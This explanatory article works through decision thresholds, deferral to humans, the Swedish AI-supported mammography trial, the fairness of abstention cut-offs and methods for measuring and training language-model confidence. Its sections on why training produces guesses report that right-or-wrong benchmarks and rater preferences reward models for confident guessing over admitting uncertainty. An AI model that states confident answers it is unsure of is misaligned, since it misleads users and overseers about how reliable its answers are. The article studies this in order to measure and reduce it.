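Medical tests are rarely conclusive, so Pauker and Kassirer derived their thresholds from the test's reliability and risks as well as the treatment's benefits and risks. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and otherwise test and base the decision on the result.

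The payoffs from the calendar example also work for a patient. Treating someone who has the disease is worth +10, treating someone who doesn't is worth −30, and the test costs 2. Say the test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it is positive for 90% of people with the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it is negative for 90% of people without it. The value of testing is then

0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 30(1 − p) − 2 = 12p − 5.

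This rises above zero at p = 5/12, or 0.42, and falls below the value of immediate treatment at p = 25/28, or 0.89. With a perfect test, the band would run from 0.20 to 0.93. The less reliable test narrows the band at both ends, but mostly at the lower end, where a false positive would lead to harmful treatment.

A test is useless, even if it is free, when neither result would change the decision. Suppose the doctor is already 97% sure that the patient has the disease. A negative result would lower this only to 78%, which is still above the 75% cut-off for treatment, so the doctor would treat the patient either way.

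Mungan (2026), in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that the standard derivation leads to too little testing. It treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but many tests return a number, and the doctor can choose how high it must be to count as positive. A higher cutoff makes sense when the disease is unlikely. Suppose raising it gives the test above a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. The testing threshold then falls from 0.42 to 0.32, so some patients who would go untested under the fixed cutoff should be tested.

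### When the probabilities are wrong

All these thresholds apply to true probabilities, but a system can only compare them with its own estimates. Suppose the calendar assistant is consistently overconfident and squares the true odds. When the true odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, it calculates 16 to 1, or 94%, and books the meeting without asking. An underconfident assistant might take the square root of the true odds instead. The table shows the true probabilities at which each of the three assistants asks when all are set to the same thresholds of 20% and 93%.

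| Assistant | True probabilities at which it asks |
|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20% to 93% |
| Overconfident | 33% to 79% |
| Underconfident | 6% to 99.5% |

Overconfidence does more harm here than underconfidence. An unnecessary question wastes at most 2 minutes, but skipping a useful one can lose up to 5.5, because at a true probability of 75% asking is worth 5.5 minutes and both alternatives are worth 0. With these values, a designer who doubts the assistant's calibration should err towards asking.

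*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer and reports that these gave better results in classifying remote-sensing images. The overconfident calendar assistant would behave correctly with thresholds of 6% and 99.5%. But to find those numbers, a designer has to know how the estimates are distorted, and could then correct the estimates instead.

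Moving the thresholds doesn't help much with cases unlike anything in the training data, where a model may be confidently wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases where the model cannot separate the possible answers, from novelty rejection, for cases too different from its training examples. A calendar assistant trained on English emails might need novelty rejection for an email in Finnish. Developers can add a separate filter to catch such cases before the model makes a prediction, without retraining the model. But the filter doesn't use what the model's outputs reveal about its mistakes.

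### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses a single penalty for rejection, but if a person handles the rejected cases, the penalty should include that person's mistakes. Learning to defer is a way of training a system to choose between its own answer and a person's. It uses past cases that record both the correct answer and the person's decision, so the system can learn where the person does better.

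Suppose the calendar assistant can pass an email to a secretary, which takes 2 minutes, and the secretary then decides whether to book the meeting. A secretary who is right 90% of the time, whether or not the user wants the meeting, has the same effect as the medical test above, so the band for handing over is 42% to 89%. The band depends on the secretary's accuracy.

| Secretary's accuracy | Probabilities at which the assistant should hand over |
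|---|---|
| 100% | 20% to 93% |
| 95% | 32% to 91% |
| 90% | 42% to 89% |
| 80% | 57% to 85% |
| 63% or less | None |

Accuracy also varies from case to case. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the user wants each of two meetings, so booking either one is worth 2. The first is with a client the secretary knows well. The secretary is right about such meetings 98% of the time, so handing the decision over is worth 5.7. The second concerns an unfamiliar project, where the secretary is right only 65% of the time, so handing it over is worth 1.1. The assistant should hand over the first decision and book the second meeting itself, even though it is equally confident about both.

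A rule based only on the machine's confidence misses this difference. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that withholding uncertain predictions from a human decision-maker assumes that people judge those cases better without help, and argues that this is often untrue. It cites evidence that most human overrides of algorithms either do no better than chance or favour groups that already have an advantage. A few people did outperform the algorithm, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them beforehand. This is a serious practical problem for learning to defer, which needs good estimates of who will outperform the algorithm.

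### Allocating radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that an uncertainty cut-off can work at scale comes from breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening in which AI software helped decide how many radiologists were needed.

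*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and after a first look they could switch on marks showing suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more. The software never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

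The software's settings were meant to put about a tenth of examinations in each score group, so a cut-off at 10 would send about a tenth for a second reading. This set the expected workload without weighing the harm of a missed cancer against the cost of a second reading. Chow's 1957 paper includes a similar approach, which fixes the rejection rate and minimises errors at that rate. In the trial, only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so the second readers had less to do than the settings implied.

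*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines these results with earlier ones from Hernström and colleagues.

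| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings, without significantly increasing false positives. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 35% fewer to 18% more, p = 0.41). The interval excluded an increase of 20% or more, which the trial was designed to rule out.

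According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers, compared with 262 and 93 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were assigned at random, most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light after more than two years, or never. Finding the slower cancers early may save lives, but finding those that would never have come to light leads to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. This favours early detection as the explanation for the rise in sensitivity, but only longer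 follow-up can confirm it.

The trial also does not show how much of the benefit came from the cut-off. The radiologists in the AI group also had the scores and marks, which Hernström and colleagues hoped would make them more alert to high-risk examinations. The cut-off clearly accounts for most of the saved readings, but the scores and marks may account for most of the additional cancers detected. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists for every woman. Detection was 4% higher, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% higher. The review warns against averaging such trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

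The radiologists' own judgement mattered too. The software flagged the riskiest 1.2% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had treated the flag as a directive, false positives would have risen considerably.

A software update can also change what a cut-off means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version from the Swedish trial with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version scored 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found at 10, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A clinic that updated the software and kept the cut-off at 10 would therefore be following a somewhat different screening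 policy from the trial's.

### Who sets the costs

Someone has to supply the payoffs for the three-way rule. LookOut came with default values, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz notes that anyone who sets thresholds directly is still assuming payoffs without stating them. For example, a user who keeps the calendar assistant's lower threshold at 20% but lets the assistant act only above 99% is treating an unwanted booking as a loss of 200 minutes. Showing users that figure might help them notice that they had asked for more caution than they wanted.

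Whoever sets the payoffs may not bear the harm from mistakes. Suppose the company that makes the calendar assistant hears about only a tenth of the harm from unwanted bookings, and so counts each one as −3 instead of −30. The best range for asking then appears to be 20% to 33%, and the assistant books every meeting to which it gives a probability above a third. By the user's own payoffs, a booking at 34% loses more than 16 minutes on average. Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities and a correctly applied rule, the company could make its users worse off.

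The original threshold model in medicine has a similar gap. *The threshold model revisited* argues that the model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences, and reformulates it to add them. The paper also finds that the original model fails when the definition of a disease includes the outcome that treatment should prevent, because the calculation counts that outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff.

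### Uneven effects of a neutral cut-off

The same thresholds can affect groups very differently. Suppose a bank's model has plenty of data on one group of loan applicants and usually estimates their chance of repaying at 5% or 95%. It has little data on a second group and usually estimates 30% or 70%. If the bank refuses applicants below 20%, accepts those above 93% and sends the rest to a loan officer, it decides immediately on almost everyone in the first group and almost nobody in the second. This can happen even if the probabilities are calibrated for both groups.

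Sargeant and colleagues examine this problem under UK law in two cases, consumer credit and the prediction of reoffending. They compare two ways of handling an uncertain prediction. With selective abstention, the system withholds the prediction and a person decides without it. With selective friction, the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag that warns of uncertainty.

Both methods in their analysis depend on a cut-off for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when a prediction is certain and 1, its maximum, at a probability of 50%. Entropy is the same at 20% and 80%, so the cut-off can't account for one error being worse than the other. In the calendar example, an entropy cut-off that starts the band at 20% would end it at 80%. The assistant would then book meetings at 85%, even though acting is worth 4 there and asking is worth 6.5.

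Abstention can burden under-represented groups because predictions about them are more often uncertain. In lending, Sargeant and colleagues expect applicants from these groups to wait longer and to depend more on which loan officer they get. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay could go through different procedures only because the model had less data on people like one of them. When the system abstains, the loan officer also loses a prediction that might have helped, even though it was uncertain.

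Tests of abstention on real data have had mixed results. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark for uncertainty and fairness methods, found that models made fewer errors when they could abstain on uncertain cases, and their error rates also tended to become more equal across groups. But among the methods it compared for predicting income, those that never abstained scored best on five of six fairness measures.

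Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone can still be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an abstention cut-off could be indirect discrimination under this test. Reducing errors is a legitimate aim, but an organisation would struggle to show that abstention was necessary when it could recalibrate the model, set thresholds separately for each group, or use friction. They consider friction legally preferable because everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker still has the prediction.

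Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether friction leads to better decisions. A loan officer who sees a flagged prediction that an applicant will repay might distrust it and refuse the loan. If this happened more often to members of one group, the flag would harm the people it was supposed to protect. Decision-makers may also ignore the warnings. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a reoffending score at sentencing as long as five written warnings came with it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings made judges more sceptical, since judges have little ability to evaluate such a tool and the score still anchors their thinking.

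Under the UK's data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, certain safeguards apply only to decisions without "meaningful human involvement", so a company has an incentive to add a human reviewer who approves whatever the model predicts. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that organisations record the model's uncertainty, whether the system showed a flag, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. They think requiring reasons is probably the strongest safeguard against automatic approval, although researchers have not yet established which kinds of record improve decisions.

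## Where the probabilities come from and whether they can be trusted

The calendar assistant needed the 90% estimate before it could apply the 93% threshold. A program that predicts loan repayments calculates a probability directly, but a language model produces text. To get a probability from a language model, developers can read the probabilities it assigns to its own words, ask it to state its confidence, ask it the same question several times and compare the answers, or train a small program to read its internal activity.

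### Getting a number out of a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A developer with access to these probabilities can score an answer by averaging the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. If the model writes "17 March" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the answer scores 0.8.

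This needs no extra calls to the model, but the score depends on the wording as well as the fact. A model that is certain of the date may be equally likely to write "17 March" and "March 17", and the first token then has a probability of only about 0.5. The probability can also be too high, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Once the reasoning ends with "so it must be 17 March", the model will almost certainly repeat that date, however weak the reasoning was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason token probabilities came out too high in its tests.

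In 2022, Kadavath and co-authors tried a variant with one more call to the model, in which they showed it its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of the word "true". According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), they found larger models reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

Asking the model to state its confidence is simpler. The developer prompts it to add a percentage to its answer, which works even when the developer can't see inside the model. The number can come in the same reply or from a second call. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) notes that stated confidence is easy to interpret and tends to rise with the quality of the answer, but is still usually too high.

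The third method relies on agreement between repeated answers. Its best-known form is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, say ten, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model compares them in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
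3. Estimate the probability p of each group. The simplest estimate is its share of the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose ten answers are sampled to the question of when a library opened. Six give 1911 in various wordings, three give 1912 and one gives 1921. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.30. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers would have an entropy of 3.32, the highest possible for ten, even if they all gave the same year. Entropy is not a probability, so an assistant that needs a probability to compare with a threshold could use the share of the largest group, which is 60% here.

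Sampling measures what Yona and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty, the chance of a conflicting answer if someone asks again. It finds some errors and misses others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so sampling would have revealed that the model was guessing. But when they asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, so sampling would have given all the probability to two wrong answers.

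A probe is a small statistical model that uses the language model's internal activity as it finishes an answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. The developer needs access to that activity and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The developer can instead train a second language model on the marked answers and run it as a classifier on each new answer, but this takes more computation.

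| Method | Input | Output | Model calls, including the answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probability for each token | An average over the answer | 1 | Varies with wording, and too high after reasoning |
| Stated confidence | A prompt that asks for a number | A percentage | 1 or 2 | Too high |
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers to the same question | The spread of meanings | 10, plus up to 45 pairs to compare | Misses errors that the model repeats |
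| Probe | Internal activity and marked examples | A probability of being right | 1, plus a small calculation | Less reliable on new kinds of question |
| Separate classifier | Question, answer and marked examples | A probability of being right | 2 | Less reliable on new kinds of question |

Model calls vary in length as well as number. When Damani and colleagues had a model analyse its own uncertainty before stating a percentage, its replies averaged 249 tokens, compared with 113 without the analysis.

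### Scoring the probabilities

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions. It gives five answers 90% confidence, and four are right. It gives the other five 60% confidence, and two are right.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap is 10 percentage points for the first five answers and 20 for the others, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Real models produce many different percentages, so researchers first group the answers into ranges of confidence. Damani and colleagues used ten ranges.

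The Brier score is calculated from each answer separately, as the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better on both measures.

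Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which neither earlier measure shows directly. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The table keeps the same ten answers, six of them right, and changes only the stated confidence.

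| Confidence in the two groups of answers | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% for all | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

An assistant that always states 60%, its overall rate of correct answers, has no calibration error, like the forecaster who gives the base rate every day. But its Brier score is worse than that of the overconfident assistant in the first row, which gives higher probabilities to its better answers.

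### Whether stated confidence matches internal signals

Damani and colleagues compared several of these methods on one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

After ordinary training on these questions, the model answered 63% correctly. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that stated 100% every time would get the same scores. The token probabilities of the same answers were also far too high, with a calibration error of 0.36, but their AUROC was 0.72. The model's stated confidence therefore left out information that its token probabilities carried about which answers were right.

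Token probabilities don't always do better. On maths problems their AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, while a separate classifier reached 0.78. When Lee and Lee tested a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on maths, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66, token probabilities 0.76, and a separately trained estimator 0.83. In both papers, after ordinary training, the best guide to the model's errors was a signal other than its stated confidence, but which signal worked best depended on the task.

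The probe's results on HotpotQA show why several scores are necessary. Its calibration error of 0.10 looks good beside 0.37, because its probabilities roughly matched how often the model was right overall. But its AUROC was 0.55, which means the probabilities barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

A model's stated confidence can match its internal confidence perfectly and still be inaccurate. A model that gives a different date each time it is asked for someone's birthday should say that it is unsure. But if a model repeatedly miscounts the letters in a word in the same way, it would report high confidence in a wrong answer, and that report would match its internal confidence. Developers can check for a match by comparing a model's statements with its repeated answers, but they need questions with known answers to check whether the confidence is accurate.

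### Why training produces guesses

Training a language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to give better answers, often using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs more than others.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining alone produces some false statements, even if every training document is accurate. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that rarely appears in its training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in that data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues predict that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

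Pretraining tends to give good calibration, because a model that systematically puts too much or too little probability on its outputs can lower its training loss by correcting this. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a 2023 chart in which the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Damani and colleagues cite several studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

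Kalai and colleagues explain this second stage by pointing out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth could give partial credit for "I don't know". Tuning models to do well on such tests therefore tends to produce models that guess.

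They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions of each test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67%.

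| Chance of being right | Average score under right-or-wrong marking | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The calendar assistant had the same cut-off when it could not ask the user, but a test designer doesn't know how much harm an error will do in practice. Kalai and colleagues accept this and say the threshold can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as the instructions state it. If they don't, either a model that often declines to answer or one that usually guesses can look better, depending on the hidden penalty for errors.

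"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks, because a separate test of false statements won't change much if every other test still rewards guessing. But its scoring scheme has only three outcomes, so it gives no credit for a hedge, a clarifying question or a partly right answer, and it penalizes a minor error as much as a dangerous one. The scheme also doesn't account for ambiguous questions. In the paper's example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. A grader who saw only the question and the reply couldn't tell that the answer was wrong.

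Human ratings, like test scores, can reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, so an invented answer can score higher than "I don't know".

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test that penalises errors, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. It was built at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The paper reported that, when the test came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

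Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it fails to give the right answer, not how often its answers are wrong overall.

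Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate in November 2026 at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason longest. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late-October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guessed more than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced.

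The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can combine the net score with either the accuracy or the hallucination rate to estimate what share of each model's responses were right, wrong or neither.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
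|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to guess at. The last column is probably more relevant to someone who has received a definite answer. The two Gemini models do best there because they leave far more questions unanswered.

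The models' ranking depends on the penalty for errors. The net score subtracts one point per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and Fable 5.2 leads with 67. With a penalty of nine points, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, the same responses would give Argon about 29, Carbon about 16, Fable 5.2 about −29 and Opus 5.5 about −90. This assumes that the models would answer the same questions under either penalty. A model that adjusts to the instructions, as Kalai and colleagues hope, would withhold more answers when the penalty is higher.

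A hallucination rate above zero isn't necessarily a fault either. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is asked 100 questions and has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on 20 and 10% on 30. If it answers whenever its chance is above 50%, it gives 57 right answers and 13 wrong ones and leaves 30 unanswered, so its hallucination rate is 13/43, or 30%. If it answers only above 75%, the rate falls to 5/55, or 9%, but it gives 12 fewer right answers. The rate therefore depends both on how well a model recognises its own errors and on how cautious its developers have made it.

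The rate also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so comparing one company's model at "high" with another's at "max" is only approximate. A low rate also doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, lower than Carbon's at high effort.

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall, and an assistant with web search could look up many of the answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

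### Rewarding accurate confidence

Penalising errors teaches a model when to answer. Damani and colleagues wanted it to report a probability too. In their method, the model reasons about the question, answers it, reasons about what might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty:

Reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 50% they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

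Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% confidence would give an average reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.20, while stating 60% would give 0.36. If the true chance is p, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

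The second result depends on the type of penalty. Logarithmic penalties also encourage honest probabilities, but they have no upper limit. Under a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer at 0% confidence would score 0, so the model could score higher by choosing wrong answers. The Brier penalty rules this out because it never exceeds 1.

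On HotpotQA, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, while accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% with ordinary training. On maths problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning. The ordinary model's calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34 when it analysed its uncertainty without having trained for it, and the specially trained model's error rose only to 0.09 when it skipped the analysis.

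The proof describes the best possible behaviour under this reward, but training may not reach it, and later work has found larger losses of accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that the method reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems. That is a difference of only about two problems out of 30, but accuracy on a programming benchmark also fell, from 32.0% to 26.7%. The paper's own method, which uses separate training signals for confidence and correctness, reached 41.6% on AIME24 and reduced overconfidence about as much as the earlier method did.

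Lee and Lee keep a single reward but ask the model for two numbers, one for its confidence in its reasoning and one for its confidence in its answer. When the answer is right, they penalise a gap between them, so the model gets the highest reward if it is confident in both. When the answer is wrong, they add a penalty for confidence in the reasoning. The table gives averages over maths tests for two of their models.

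| Model and training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 56.9% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Damani and colleagues | 54.8% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and Lee | 56.5% | 0.18 |
| Llama-8B, ordinary | 59.5% | 0.35 |
| Llama-8B, Damani and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.29 |
| Llama-8B, Lee and Lee | 56.7% | 0.25 |

The original method lowers accuracy by two to seven points across these models, and the newer method recovers only part of that loss on Llama-8B. These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They are far smaller than the leading commercial models, so the size of the trade-off in those larger models is unknown.

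*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies another limit of this type of training, which is that it can only strengthen or weaken confidence values the model already produces. If a model states 95% or 100% almost every time, the training rarely has a 40% to reward.

### When the questions change

Developers usually measure calibration on questions similar to those in training, but users ask about other things. Damani and colleagues trained models on HotpotQA, then tested them on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

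| Source of the confidence | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Average on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Stated, after training with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Every method got worse on unfamiliar questions. The probe lost most of its advantage, probably because it had learned how often the model was right on HotpotQA rather than how to recognise an error. The model trained with the Brier penalty did best, but its average gap of 21 points was still large. It also assigned contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100%, such as 70% for one date and 60% for another.

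Calibration held up better with Lee and Lee's method. After training on maths, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.15 on maths and 0.17 on unrelated questions. But its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.69, so its confidence was much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. For an assistant that must choose which cases to ask about, that drop may matter more than the rise in calibration error.

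With a gap this large, following the thresholds from the calendar example can do harm. If the assistant's confidence is 21 points too high, it might report 93% and book the meeting when the true probability is 72%. Booking then loses 1.2 minutes on average, while asking would have gained 5.2.

A developer can check for such a gap before relying on the numbers. If an assistant gives 90% as its confidence on each of 100 real requests and someone marks the results, chance alone would rarely move the share of right answers more than about 9 points from 90%, so a 21-point gap would almost certainly show up. The check is worth repeating whenever the assistant takes on a new kind of request, because an assistant that is well calibrated on calendars may be poorly calibrated on invoices.

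## Returning several options or readings

Even when a model's probabilities are unreliable, a developer can use them to build lists of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with any model that scores the possible answers. It needs past cases that resemble the new ones and have known answers.

### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a program suggests diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions, and its developer wants lists that contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common procedure, split conformal prediction. It goes like this:

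1. Collect calibration cases that the model did not see in training, here 99 photographs with known diagnoses.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.30.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis that would score 0.80 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20.

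For a patient whose four possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, the program lists the first two.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the right diagnosis. The model's probabilities don't need to be accurate for this to hold, but a weak model produces longer lists. If the 90th score had been 0.95, for example, the program would have listed all four diagnoses.

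Exchangeability fails when new cases differ from the calibration cases. This might happen if a clinic uses a different camera, or if doctors consult the program only about patients who puzzle them. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) criticise an earlier experiment because its researchers had hand-picked the images, so the stated rate no longer applied.

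Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over patients, and the rate can be lower for some of them. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients have common conditions and 20 have rare ones. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 78 of the 80 and 12 of the 20, they reach 90% overall but only 60% for people with rare conditions. If the model's probabilities for the patient above are accurate, that patient's list has a 75% chance of containing the right diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee a rate for every individual case without further assumptions about the data. Some papers nevertheless describe conformal lists as "personalized". Developers can aim for the rate within groups defined in advance, but this takes more data.

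The rate also depends on which calibration cases the developer happened to collect. With 99 cases, the long-run rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

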